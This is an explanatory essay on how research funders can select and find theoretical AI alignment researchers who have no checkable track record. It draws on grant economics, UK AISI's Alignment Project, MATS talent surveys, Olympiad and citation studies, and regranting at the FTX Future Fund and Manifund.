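# Choosing which theoretical researchers to fund when they have no track record that outsiders can check

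## What the funder has to decide, and which evidence is missing

Most research funders choose among applicants by their past work and their proposals. For some theoretical work, neither helps much. Take a mathematician with a doctorate in dynamical systems who has published nothing on artificial intelligence. She asks for three years of salary to work out what it means for a system to have goals. She would study when it is correct to say that a bacterium, a chess program or a trained neural network wants something, and whether anyone could identify the goal by examining the system's inner workings. She has no experiment to propose and cannot say what the answer will look like. She might clear up a question that a lot of other work depends on, or she might spend three years on definitions that nobody uses, and the funder has to decide before finding out which.

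### The field she wants to enter

Her question belongs to the field of AI alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, describes alignment as developing AI systems that follow human goals without unintended or harmful behaviour. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets a stricter standard, under which the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems must stay acceptably compatible with human values even in the worst case, including when someone is trying to make them fail.

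Her research is conceptual, while much alignment research is experimental. It produces definitions, arguments, problem statements or theorems rather than experiments or products. Her specific area is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and world models are, pursued as a route to alignment.

A common starting point for such work is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised model of an agent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) builds it up from the informal idea that an intelligent agent forms sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans that lead to its goals. In the mathematical version, learning from ignorance becomes Bayesian updating. The preference for simple explanations becomes the Solomonoff prior, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives a program of length *n* bits a weight of roughly 2 to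 the power of −*n*. Planning becomes maximising expected utility. The result is precise, but no real computer could run it. AIXI also takes the goal as given, so it doesn't answer the mathematician's question, as it offers no test for whether a system that somebody has found or trained has a goal.

### Science before a paradigm

People in the field often call this kind of work pre-paradigmatic, meaning that the field has not yet agreed on its basic concepts, methods or standards of success. The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, scientists in normal periods adhere to a shared paradigm, which supplies them with puzzles to solve. This makes a funder's job easier. A referee in number theory, for example, can recognise a better bound as progress without knowing who proved it.

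The synopsis *Thomas Kuhn's Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes a field before it has a paradigm. Researchers interpret the same phenomena differently, then form schools that each stress one part of the facts and compete for dominance. One school eventually wins because it seems better than its rivals, though it doesn't have to explain everything. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, applies this picture to alignment, but adds that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm, even though they lack agreed concepts, theories and methods.

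People disagree about whether Kuhn's picture fits alignment. Kuhn argued from historical cases, mostly in the natural sciences, whereas alignment researchers want to make a particular artefact safe, which is closer to engineering. The label also suits agent foundations much better than it suits the study of trained networks' internals, where researchers have real objects to experiment on and share tools with the rest of machine learning. Some critics think the label hurts the people who use it, because outsiders who hear that a field has no standards have a reason to trust its claims less.

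The most important disagreement for a funder is over what a researcher should do in a pre-paradigmatic field. Some people think she should put a lot of effort into explaining how she sees the problem, so that a common framework can form. Others think explanation rarely wins anyone over, and that she should use her framework to solve a problem that people in other schools already consider important. The second view seems closer to Kuhn's account of how a school wins, and it gives a funder something to look for. But it sets a demanding standard for someone in her first year, who may need that time just to find the right question. On either view, the state of the field explains why evidence is scarce, but it isn't evidence that a given applicant is good.

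### Three separate gaps

Alignment research has no agreed measure of success. Mainstream machine learning has public benchmarks that let outsiders compare two results. Navaie argues that alignment researchers have to show that a system will not fail catastrophically, and no list of passed tests can show that. Navaie also coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. This evidence is weak because only one person did the coding, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to about 28%. The ten papers also came from the branches closest to machine learning, such as training from human feedback and interpretability, so they bear only indirectly on work on definitions and theorems. Theory is easier to check in one respect, since a referee can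 check a proof. But the funder is paying for a definition of "goal" that captures what makes an AI system dangerous, and a proof cannot settle whether the theorem's definition does that.

Delay is a different problem, and it can occur even when success is well defined. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, mention the Wolfskehl Prize for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It was announced in 1908, and Andrew Wiles received it in 1997. Mathematicians knew throughout that time what would count as a proof and who could check one, but a funder choosing among number theorists in 1950 still had no result to go by.

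The funder also has to decide who judges the work. Suppose the mathematician delivers her definition on time. An experimentalist may see no use for it, a theorist from another school may say that she has formalised the wrong notion, and theorists from her own school may admire it because they share her assumptions. Their average score would depend about as much on who sat on the panel as on the work. Even after ten years, when the funder has her results, it may still have no agreed way to score them and no judge whom all sides accept.

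### Why the money comes first

Carnehl and colleagues describe grants as "upfront payments without contractible goals". A contract needs a condition that a court or an auditor could check, and nobody can write "understand what goals are" as such a condition. The usual alternatives do not suit her either. Patents tie the reward to what the market will pay, and there is no market for a definition of goals. Prizes work when everybody knows what would count as winning. Where the target is vague, Carnehl and colleagues think that money in advance may be the more compelling incentive. (There is also the plain matter of rent. A prize does not support anyone during the three years before she wins it.)

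A funder who pays first faces two problems, which economists call hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information is what one side knows and the other does not, such as how good the idea behind a proposal is. Hidden action is what one side does unobserved, such as how a grantee spends her time once the money has arrived. The standard remedies are evaluation beforehand, by referees for example, and evaluation afterwards, which rewards people for what they produced and so gives them a reason to work. All three gaps weaken these remedies. Evaluation beforehand is noisy when judges disagree, and there is little evidence for evaluation afterwards when results are years away and hard to score.

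Noisy scoring also changes who applies. In a model by Adda and Ottaviani that Carnehl and colleagues summarise, researchers know their own merit, applying takes effort, and the funder accepts everyone whose score clears a threshold. Noisier scores make success depend less on merit, so more weak candidates apply. A funder of pre-paradigmatic work should therefore expect applicants to be weaker on average as well as harder to judge. The assumption that applicants know their own merit is doubtful for someone entering a new field, so the effect may be smaller here.

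### A person or a project

A funder who chooses a project judges its plan, asking whether the question matters, whether the method could answer it, and whether the budget fits. Choosing a person is a bet that she will notice when her plan is bad and find a better one. The difference is large for a mathematician, because if she could list her milestones for the third year, she would already have much of the answer.

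The economic case for giving researchers this freedom comes from a model by Aghion and co-authors, which Carnehl and colleagues use to justify grants. In the model, scientists accept lower pay in return for choosing their own questions. Early in research, when nobody can tell what a line of work is worth commercially, letting them choose is efficient even though some will wander off. This theoretical result does not show which scientists to pick. Giving them this freedom also makes choosing the right scientists more important, because a funder who gives up milestones loses the main way of noticing a mistake early.

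So the funder has to learn about the person without the obvious source of evidence, a legible track record. This consists of past achievements that someone outside the field can verify and rank, such as papers, prizes or degrees. The mathematician has a legible track record in dynamical systems but none in alignment, and the funder has to judge how much the work in dynamical systems should count.

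The remaining sources are indirect:

- A referrer is a person whose opinion of a candidate the funder uses as evidence.
- A work test is a task that resembles the research the candidate would do if funded.
- A residency is a funded period of weeks or months in which candidates do research where others can observe it.
- A regrantor receives a budget from the funder and the authority to choose grantees, sometimes subject to the funder's veto.

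The validity of any such signal is its correlation with later performance, which is zero for a useless signal and one for a perfect one. Calculating it requires a measure of later performance, and because funders lack one, they also have trouble learning which signals work.

A funder can make two kinds of error: a false positive, which is a grant to someone who does not produce valuable work, and a false negative, which is the rejection of someone who would have. False positives are much easier for funders to see, because a disappointing grantee stays in their records, while a rejected applicant usually takes another job and nobody learns what she might have done. How a funder weighs these errors should shape how it decides. Under a champion rule, the funder supports a candidate if even one evaluator is strongly convinced, accepting more false positives in the hope of fewer false negatives.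 The stakes are higher with long-horizon support, which funds a person for several years without fixed deliverables.

Relying on personal opinion has two drawbacks of its own. One is insularity, where a field narrows to the people and ideas that the selectors already know. The other is patronage, where a researcher's living depends on the personal favour of one or a few funders.

### Who funds and trains such people

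A handful of organisations matter for applicants like the mathematician:

- The Long-Term Future Fund, part of Effective Altruism Funds, makes grants, many of them to individuals, for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including those from AI.
- Manifund is a charitable funding platform where people post proposals in public and where some regrantors hold budgets.
- ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose teams include specialists in category theory and formal verification. In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* still marked funding under the programme as open.
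- MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors for a period of full-time work.
- PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, began as a fellowship for researchers who bring ideas from other disciplines to alignment.
- Iliad organises conferences and training on the mathematics of alignment.

### How a large public programme chose

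UK AISI's Alignment Project is a useful contrast because it had more money than most funders of this work and published its rules. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, a shortlist of 101, and 60 awards. The winners came from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

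Fewer than one in thirteen applicants won a grant, but about six in ten of those shortlisted did, so most of the selection happened at the first stage. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed applicants up to 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and timeline and 200 for the budget, plus a list of the team's five most relevant research outputs. The first results were due one week after the deadline. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor from the institute, before an independent panel assessed them and a selection board decided. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors had no seat on the panel in order to guard against "advocacy bias". This precaution is reasonable, but it is close to the opposite of a champion rule, because the person who knew the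 applicant's thinking best had no vote.

The institute judged every proposal on five criteria, and an applicant had to pass all of them.

| Criterion | What the institute wanted | The mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that advances the research priorities | Probably passes, though defining the problem is part of the work |
| Feasibility | Clear objectives, method and expected outcomes, within time and budget | Fails if she describes the three-year question honestly |
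| Innovation | An original approach that goes beyond incremental improvement | Passes |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a path to impact | Doubtful: she can promise papers, but not their use |
| Capacity to deliver | Expertise, experience and a track record | Weak: good mathematics, nothing in the field |

Her topic was not the obstacle, since UK AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two challenges, one of which is how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and it is hard to say what an attempt is without some notion of a goal. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI also hopes that formalising some intuitive concept will make intractable problems approachable, as entropy did for information theory. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI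 alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI, announcing its contribution, spoke of the need to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas".

Her lack of a record was a more serious problem. UK AISI told career changers without much research experience that evidence of having delivered work in the field was important and that approval was less likely without it. She had to pass every criterion, so even a brilliant idea could not make up for her missing record. One of the three projects that UK AISI chose to illustrate the portfolio is highly theoretical. It applies mechanism design to AI control, and its leaders hold named chairs in economics at Yale and MIT. Three examples out of sixty prove little about the rest, but they are consistent with a process that was open to theory and cautious about unproven theorists.

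The practical terms would have been awkward too. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organisation, although the institute was willing to match independent researchers with one. It recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, while she wants three years. It paid monthly in arrears, against milestone reports, and gave advances only in exceptional circumstances, whereas Carnehl and colleagues describe upfront payment. Paying in arrears protects a public body well against hidden action, and it suits work whose milestones somebody can name. UK AISI's *Grants* lists the same payment terms for the institute's Challenge Fund, so they look like a general policy rather than a considered view about alignment theory.

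She could have narrowed her request to a one-year project to prove a theorem about goals in some restricted class of dynamical systems, hosted by a university and with an established alignment researcher as collaborator. That proposal might have passed all five criteria, but the funder would then have paid for a well-specified piece of mathematics, and the open-ended question would have had to wait for another funder.

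She also couldn't count on trying again soon. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. By mid-August, UK AISI had changed its notice on *The Alignment Project* to say that applications were closed, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, and that it expected to offer other academic grants instead.

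## Deciding what to look for in a candidate

People who have thought about research in unformed fields disagree about what makes someone good at it. Some put technical ability first, while others care more about independence or seeing the real difficulty without help. Most of these views rest on the experience of a few people. Economists and network scientists have studied research careers with large datasets, which help to test some of the claims, although none of them covers alignment.

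### What organisations say they need

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people in AI safety, including senior researchers, leaders of organisations and funders, about the talent they needed. It sorted researchers into three types:

- Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory with experimental work. They choose between research agendas using their own model of the problem.
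- Iterators are strong experimentalists who run many experiments quickly and learn from each one.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating.

The mathematician who wants to study goals is most like a connector, although most of the connectors MATS had in mind could also design and run experiments.

Interviewees mostly wanted iterators, and organisations of 10 to 30 people also wanted amplifiers. Few wanted connectors. A small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's idea, so it has little use for a newcomer with a different one. Even funders of independent researchers told MATS they preferred more proposals in a few established directions to many speculative new agendas. These preferences hurt the mathematician's job prospects, but they are weak evidence of the value of her work. One reader objected that asking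 existing organisations how many connectors they want is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

The interviewees also explained why good connectors are rare. Nobody has an established method for training them. People learn to reason about AI risk mainly through long practice and by arguing with experienced researchers, who have little time to spare. While learning, they produce few finished results, and inexperienced connectors tend to contribute little. Good connectors are also hard to identify. A few interviewees trusted measures of general intelligence or a programming test, but the most common view was that several experts had to talk with a candidate at length, usually over some weeks.

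MATS Research followed this up with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Organisations still preferred iterators, but most of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the daily experimental work. The follow-up describes connectors more ambitiously, as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which suits the mathematician better than the 2024 description. It also calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Taste here means the ability to find promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance.

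A funder shouldn't rely too heavily on either survey. MATS Research calls the follow-up a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and employers' predictions of what they will want in two years may be wrong. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the author replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound to him.

### Whether success in another field carries over

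The mathematician's good record in dynamical systems is the most solid thing in her application. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of agent foundations, warns funders against relying on that kind of record. He argues that "geniuses" from fields with tight feedback loops, where researchers soon find out whether a result is good, may do less well where feedback is slow. They also chose a field in which their talent would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. Whatever alignment requires is rare, so any particular genius probably lacks it. Yudkowsky concludes that a funder cannot pay a group of them $5 million each and expect great alignment research. He adds that neither they nor the funder could tell good work from bad.

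Some of these reasons are better than others. The rarity of the skill counts against every candidate, so it gives no reason to prefer an unproven one to a proven one. The point about choosing a legible field is about motives, and it is weaker when somebody gives up a promising career for research that few people reward. The claim about feedback is the most interesting because evidence could support or refute it.

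Yudkowsky instead looks for the ability to notice fatal difficulties without somebody else pointing them out, which he admits he doesn't know how to train. In his view, a core researcher could have written his list of difficulties unprompted, so reading the list and agreeing with it doesn't show that ability. He concedes that very talented people have a better chance of making core contributions than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, are genuinely interested and have done the reading. The mathematician might well fit that description, so even in his view she might have a better chance than most.

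In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth argues for recruiting people with strong technical backgrounds. He starts from the claim that most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy rather than important. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

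Wentworth's explanation begins with selection. One newcomer might spend a few months on a hard problem, correctly see that she is getting nowhere, and leave for policy work, while another picks an easier problem, produces small results and keeps his funding. When this happens across a field, the people who remain mostly work on easy problems, even if nobody intended it. Wentworth also thinks that many newcomers notice the hard part, see no way to start, switch to something easier within seconds, and then find a reason why the easier problem was worth doing.

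He thinks people who can see a way to start are much less likely to turn back. In his experience physicists often can, and he thinks the work requires roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. He blames the shortage of such people on recruiting through university effective altruism clubs, which bring in fairly typical science undergraduates. He would also like the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they don't absorb its habits.

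In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth explained that he chose physicists more for the many applied mathematical tools they know than for raw intelligence. People usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they have studied and borrowing a method that worked there. A mathematician might ask, for example, whether a goal behaves like an attractor, a set of states that a system tends to return to after a small push. A candidate who knows only one area of mathematics can try fewer such comparisons. Wentworth thinks self-study can supply most of this knowledge, provided the person stays motivated.

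His evidence is thin. He points to the people at Iliad's conference, many of whom he thought were making progress, but they had chosen to attend an event on the mathematics of alignment. Their progress doesn't show what would happen if a funder recruited physicists who had shown no such interest. A later reviewer of the essay thought that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another reader doubted that a group of recruited physicists would be very productive.

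Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Wentworth says that physicists find a way to approach a problem once they understand its hard parts, while Yudkowsky doubts that most accomplished outsiders would come to understand them. A funder can therefore check both whether a candidate understands what makes the problem hard and whether she knows enough to try something.

One commenter on the essay proposed looking instead for good judgement about what makes sense when nobody else can confirm it, the ability to form new concepts and to move between details and the big picture, and above all a willingness to stay confused for a long time. The commenter noted that Darwin and Einstein each went years without publishable results on their main question. Another participant replied that, among people with these aspirations, he had seen promising output only from those who were also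 visibly quite smart. That seems a fair warning against treating patience and creativity as substitutes for ability.

### Seers and craftspeople

In *The Trouble With Physics*, Lee Smolin (2006), a theoretical physicist who works on quantum gravity, distinguishes craftspeople from seers. Craftspeople excel at the techniques of an established science, and most took it up because they were good at it at school. Seers took it up because they had questions that their schoolbooks did not answer, and they are good at spotting a hidden assumption or a new line of research. A seer must still know the subject thoroughly and be able to use its tools, but need not be the best technician. Newton is the only person Smolin can think of who was both a visionary and the best mathematician of his day.

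*New Einsteins need positive environment, independent spirit* (Smolin 2006) compares physicists to climbers in fog who can see only which way is up from where they stand, an image Smolin credits to Eric Weinstein. Good technical climbers quickly reach the nearest hilltop and get stuck there. Finding a higher mountain takes people who are willing to go down and cross valleys, and they look slow to anyone who measures height gained. On this view, technical skill is a minimum requirement, and skill well beyond that minimum does little to help a funder predict who will find a higher mountain.

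In *Why No 'New Einstein'?*, Smolin (2005) also explains why such people tend to have weak records. Anyone developing new ideas has to develop the techniques as well, so each paper takes longer. Fewer people work on the same subject, so fewer cite the result. Powerful senior scientists promote those who join their research programmes and have less reason to help someone who starts her own.

Smolin advises funding individuals rather than research programmes. He suggests a small number of ten-year fellowships for theorists under 40 whose work cannot be classified as a contribution to an existing approach. In *Mixed Reactions to 'No New Einstein'* (2006), he compares this to venture capital. A successful investor told him that if more than 10% of the companies his firm backed were making money after five years, the firm was taking too little risk. The comparison supports accepting many failures,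 but an investor can see which companies make money. A funder of conceptual work may fail to recognise its successes, and then it cannot judge from a high failure rate whether it is taking the right risks.

Smolin thinks original people are fairly easy to recognise. Stuart Kauffman, a pioneer in the study of complex systems, told him that people who will have many original ideas have already had several within a few years of their doctorate. In the job applications Smolin has read, original people have good single-author papers and seldom collaborate with people senior to them. They choose projects that would matter a great deal if they worked, and propose ideas he hasn't heard before.

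Smolin has read many applications and his advice is useful, but it is not based on a study. He reasons largely from people who succeeded, such as Einstein, and nobody has counted the independent thinkers who matched his description and failed. He also worked on rivals to string theory, the dominant approach, so his criteria favour people in a position like his own. To his credit, he says that any department could try his proposals and measure the outcome after a decade or so.

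### Olympiad scores and later research

The best data on early ability come from mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) follows all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Participants attempt six problems worth seven points each. The paper compares their scores with their later doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics, invitations to speak at the field's main congress, and Fields Medals, which are among the highest honours in mathematics.

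People with higher scores did better on all of these measures, and points on the hardest problems were especially informative. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading mathematics departments, yet a funder would normally give more weight to the doctorate than to a competition the candidate entered at 17.

But the fifty-fold difference is between two small probabilities. About 0.2% of participants (nine or ten people) won a Fields Medal, and about 8% (some 380) won gold. Even if every Fields medallist had won gold, about 97% of gold medallists would not have won a Fields Medal. Only 22% of all participants earned a doctorate in mathematics. A high score is evidence that someone could do outstanding research, but not that she will want to.

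The study is directly relevant to Yudkowsky's point about feedback. An Olympiad problem has a known solution, and contestants have a few hours to find it without books or help. Research problems may have no solution and can take years, so the results show that talent measured with very fast feedback does carry over to slower work. But they show this within a single field, where referees can check proofs and agree about what counts as an achievement. Agarwal and Gaule note that research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses, which the contest doesn't measure. Forming concepts is much of the job in agent foundations, so the evidence only partly applies there.

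Their other main finding is that participants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer mathematics publications and receive 56% fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same score. A funder who ranks candidates by their papers is therefore partly ranking them by the opportunities they had.

### Rating a person from her papers

A funder might hope to separate a published researcher's ability from her luck. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tried to do this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, using the publications of 2,887 physicists and data on scientists in other fields. After adjusting for most scientists writing more papers early in their careers, they found that a scientist's most influential paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of her papers. A researcher without a major success may therefore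 still have her best paper ahead of her.

Their model treats the impact of a paper as a product, *c* = *Q* × *p*. Here *c* is the number of citations, *p* is luck, which varies from paper to paper, and *Q* is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout her career. The survey *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for estimating it:

*Q* = exp(average of log *c* over all her papers − *μ*)

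*μ* is the average of log *p*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so averaging over many papers largely cancels out the luck and leaves something close to *Q*. Sinatra and colleagues report that *Q* predicts total citations, prizes and the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

The formula also shows why the model is of little help with newcomers. With a single paper, nobody can tell a high *Q* from good luck. The error in the average logarithm shrinks only with the square root of the number of papers, so halving it takes four times as many. Suppose, for illustration, that luck typically multiplies or divides a paper's citations by three. The estimate of *Q* would then typically be off by a factor of 3 after one paper, 1.7 after four and 1.3 after sixteen. It would take about thirty papers to show with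 reasonable confidence that somebody's *Q* was 50% above the typical level, and each would need time to gather citations. The mathematician has no papers in alignment. She may have enough in dynamical systems for a rough estimate, but it is unclear whether her *Q* would stay the same in a new field.

Other researchers have tested and challenged the model. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) finds that the model also fits data on other creative careers and does significantly better than one in which everyone has the same ability. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) accepts it as a way of comparing people but finds that it misses changes within a career, such as periods of unusually strong work. If so, even a long record may partly reflect a strong period that has ended.

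*Q* may not measure ability, either. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites studies of misprints that spread between reference lists, which suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. A simple model of random copying does not fit the data of Sinatra and colleagues, but according to the article, an improved version could. If so, some scientists could have consistently well-cited papers without being consistently better.

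Citations are an even weaker guide to conceptual alignment work. Few people work on agent foundations, so few can cite a good definition, and researchers share many of their ideas in forum posts that citation databases may not count. A definition can also attract citations because it is easy to prove theorems about, whether or not it captures what makes a system dangerous. Luck probably matters here too, so one impressive essay or one failed project is weak evidence about a person, and a funder learns more from several attempts at different questions.

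### Traits that a funder can observe

The evidence suggests some things to look for, though not a formula. One is independence, which is easy to confuse with isolation. Smolin values single-author papers, but MATS's interviewees thought connectors needed regular debate with other people, and a commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters. So a funder should ask who argues with the candidate, as well as who her co-authors are.

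For a year or two, persistence may be impossible to tell apart from being stuck. It helps to ask the candidate which approaches she has given up and why. Someone who is making progress on a hard question can usually explain why several obvious answers fail, even if she has no answer of her own.

| Trait | Evidence for it | How someone can fake or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and broad mathematics | Good within mathematics, from Agarwal and Gaule; for alignment, mainly Wentworth's experience | It may reflect speed on problems that other people set. A short publication list may reflect a lack of opportunity. |
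| Several original ideas already | Kauffman's remark and Smolin's reading of applications | An idea can seem new to a reader who doesn't know the literature, or it may be her supervisor's. |
| Choosing her own problems | Smolin's experience and examples from history | She may work alone because nobody finds the problem worthwhile. |
| Seeing the main difficulty unprompted | Yudkowsky's judgement | She can learn the published objections and repeat them. |
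| Staying with a hard question | Wentworth's account of why people turn away, and famous cases such as Darwin | She may be stuck. Equally, someone who gives up may have judged the problem correctly. |
| Improving her ideas through debate | The view of MATS's interviewees | An agreeable candidate can simply adopt the interviewer's opinions. |

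## Finding candidates through open calls, nominators and regrantors

A funder can only choose among the candidates it hears about. Even if it knows exactly what it wants in a theorist, it will miss a good one who never hears of the funder and whom nobody mentions. This kind of false negative is the hardest to notice because the funder has no rejected application to review.

Funders of individuals mostly find candidates in three ways. In an open call, anyone may apply. In confidential nomination, the funder asks selected people to suggest candidates, who neither apply nor know that anyone is considering them. In regranting, regrantors both find the candidates and choose among them.

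| | Open call | Confidential nomination | Regranting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears of it | Anyone the advertising reaches | Only the nominators | Mostly the regrantors' contacts |
| Who bears the cost of searching | Applicants, who write proposals, and staff, who read them | Nominators, then the staff who collect opinions on each name | Regrantors, who may be unpaid |
| Who decides | Staff or a panel | A committee | One regrantor, usually subject to a veto |
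| Whom it misses | People who don't see the call, or who write poor proposals | People whom no nominator knows or thinks of | People outside the regrantors' circles |

### The Future Fund's comparison

The FTX Future Fund (2022), the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried an open call and regranting at the same time. By the end of June 2022, four months after its launch, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its staff found some recipients directly.

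| Channel | Grants | Total | Grants under $50,000 | Grants for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 110 | 60 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 6 | 15 |
| Staff's own finds | 25 | $73 million | 3 | 1 |

The open call lasted three weeks and drew over 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. First reviewers gave 20% of the applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund accepted 18% of those, which accounted for about 60 of the 69 grants. Hardly anyone with a first score below 4 got money. Perhaps the first reviewers judged well, but a theorist whose proposal puzzled her first reviewer had very little chance. Staff also complained that many proposals were too vague, and said they found prototypes more interesting than abstract descriptions. That preference is sensible when choosing start-ups, but it puts researchers with conceptual questions, such as what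 a goal is, at a disadvantage.

The fund recruited over 100 people as regrantors and gave them budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, wrote to him, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within a day, so he could accept it before a law firm's job offer expired. He hadn't applied for a grant, and the fund probably wouldn't have found him through an open call.

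By June the staff clearly preferred regranting. They thought most of the regrants were opportunities they wouldn't otherwise have known about, and these were about as good as their other grants. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar. The open call took about twice as long as they had hoped, largely because they kept debating borderline cases.

This comparison supports only a limited conclusion because it counts the staff's time. A commenter asked whether anyone had counted the regrantors' time as well. Regranting helps a funder that is short of staff, but it does so by moving much of the work of searching to other people rather than eliminating it. An open call similarly moves work to applicants, over 1,600 of whom wrote proposals that weren't funded. The results also came from a minority of the regrantors, since more than half had made no grants by June.

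The judgement of quality is also weak, because the people who had designed the programme made it within four months, before most grantees could have produced much. The staff said the signs from new projects and new people were promising, but that it was too early to tell. They also estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor. But 11 large grants made up $23 million of the $31 million, and the 110 small ones came to about $2 million. The staff could have disliked every small grant and still given the same estimate, and the small grants are the ones most like a first grant to an unknown theorist.

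The open call's results are also poor evidence of what a longer and better advertised call would find. The staff had hoped it would bring in capable outsiders, but most of the applications they liked came from people already working in their areas or from the effective altruism community. A commenter pointed out that three weeks is a short time for someone with a full-time job to hear of a fund, come up with a project and write it up. Another first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed, despite already being connected to effective altruism.

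The open call did lead to a $1.5 million grant for Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. The fund's staff listed it among the projects they might not otherwise have considered. Like the mathematician, Levine came from another part of mathematics, although he was a professor at a well-known university and she is not. One grant can't show how often open calls find such people, but it does show that a fund with over 100 regrantors could still learn about a good candidate from his own application.

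The fund kept its list of regrantors private. Commenters defended this because regrantors on a public list would be flooded with requests and flattery, and applicants could tailor their projects to the regrantor who was easiest to persuade. One commenter said the open call had made up for the secrecy by giving strangers somewhere to apply, and asked how the fund would now find people on the periphery. This worry seems right to me because the fund had no plans to repeat the call in the next few months. It intended to review regranting more systematically in the autumn, but FTX collapsed in November and the fund's team resigned.

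### What Clearer Thinking's evaluators learned

An open call can spare most rejected applicants a lot of work by starting with a short form, though this leaves them little room to explain a difficult idea. Clearer Thinking (2022), which makes tools for better reasoning, used money from the Future Fund's regranting programme to run its own call. It planned around 20 grants of $10,000 to $500,000. The first form took about 20 minutes, and only applicants who passed it went on to two or three longer rounds.

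The evaluators narrowed over 630 proposals to 37 finalists, about 6%. They also sought outside views through Clearer Thinking's *$13,000 of prizes for changing our minds about who to fund*, which offered rewards to people who gave good arguments about the projects that were then finalists or predicted which ones would win.

Clearer Thinking later described what had surprised the evaluators. Two volcanologists persuaded them that researchers had given too little attention to the likelihood and possible locations of very large eruptions. Another team had asked health organisations why poor countries rarely screen people for vitamin B12 deficiency, and concluded that the tests cost too much. The evaluators were also surprised by how much more money some existing organisations could use. They warned that specialists might find none of this new.

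An open call can therefore teach a funder about subjects it hadn't thought to look into. But theoretical proposals can be hard to judge. A reader with no training in volcanology can see why it matters that nobody has measured a risk, but will find it much harder to see why one definition of a goal is better than another. A funder therefore needs to find qualified readers before it invites theorists to apply. When the blogger Scott Alexander ran a grants programme in 2021, he received 656 applications. He explained in *ACX Grants Results* that he had turned some projects down because he couldn't find anyone qualified to evaluate them.

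### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund began regranting in 2023, when an anonymous donor who liked the Future Fund's regranting program offered about $1.5 million. Manifund gave five well-known people budgets of up to about $400,000 each. It added 11 budgets of about $50,000 each, mostly from its own funds, and gave some of these to people who had never made grants. The smaller regrantors initiated 11 grants from a pool of $400,000, while the larger ones initiated five from $1.4 million. Manifund thought a $400,000 budget was too small to make busy, sought-after people spend much time searching. The larger regrantors left much of their money unspent until the last weeks of the year, then granted it in a rush. Manifund doubted that this was because the best opportunities had all appeared in December.

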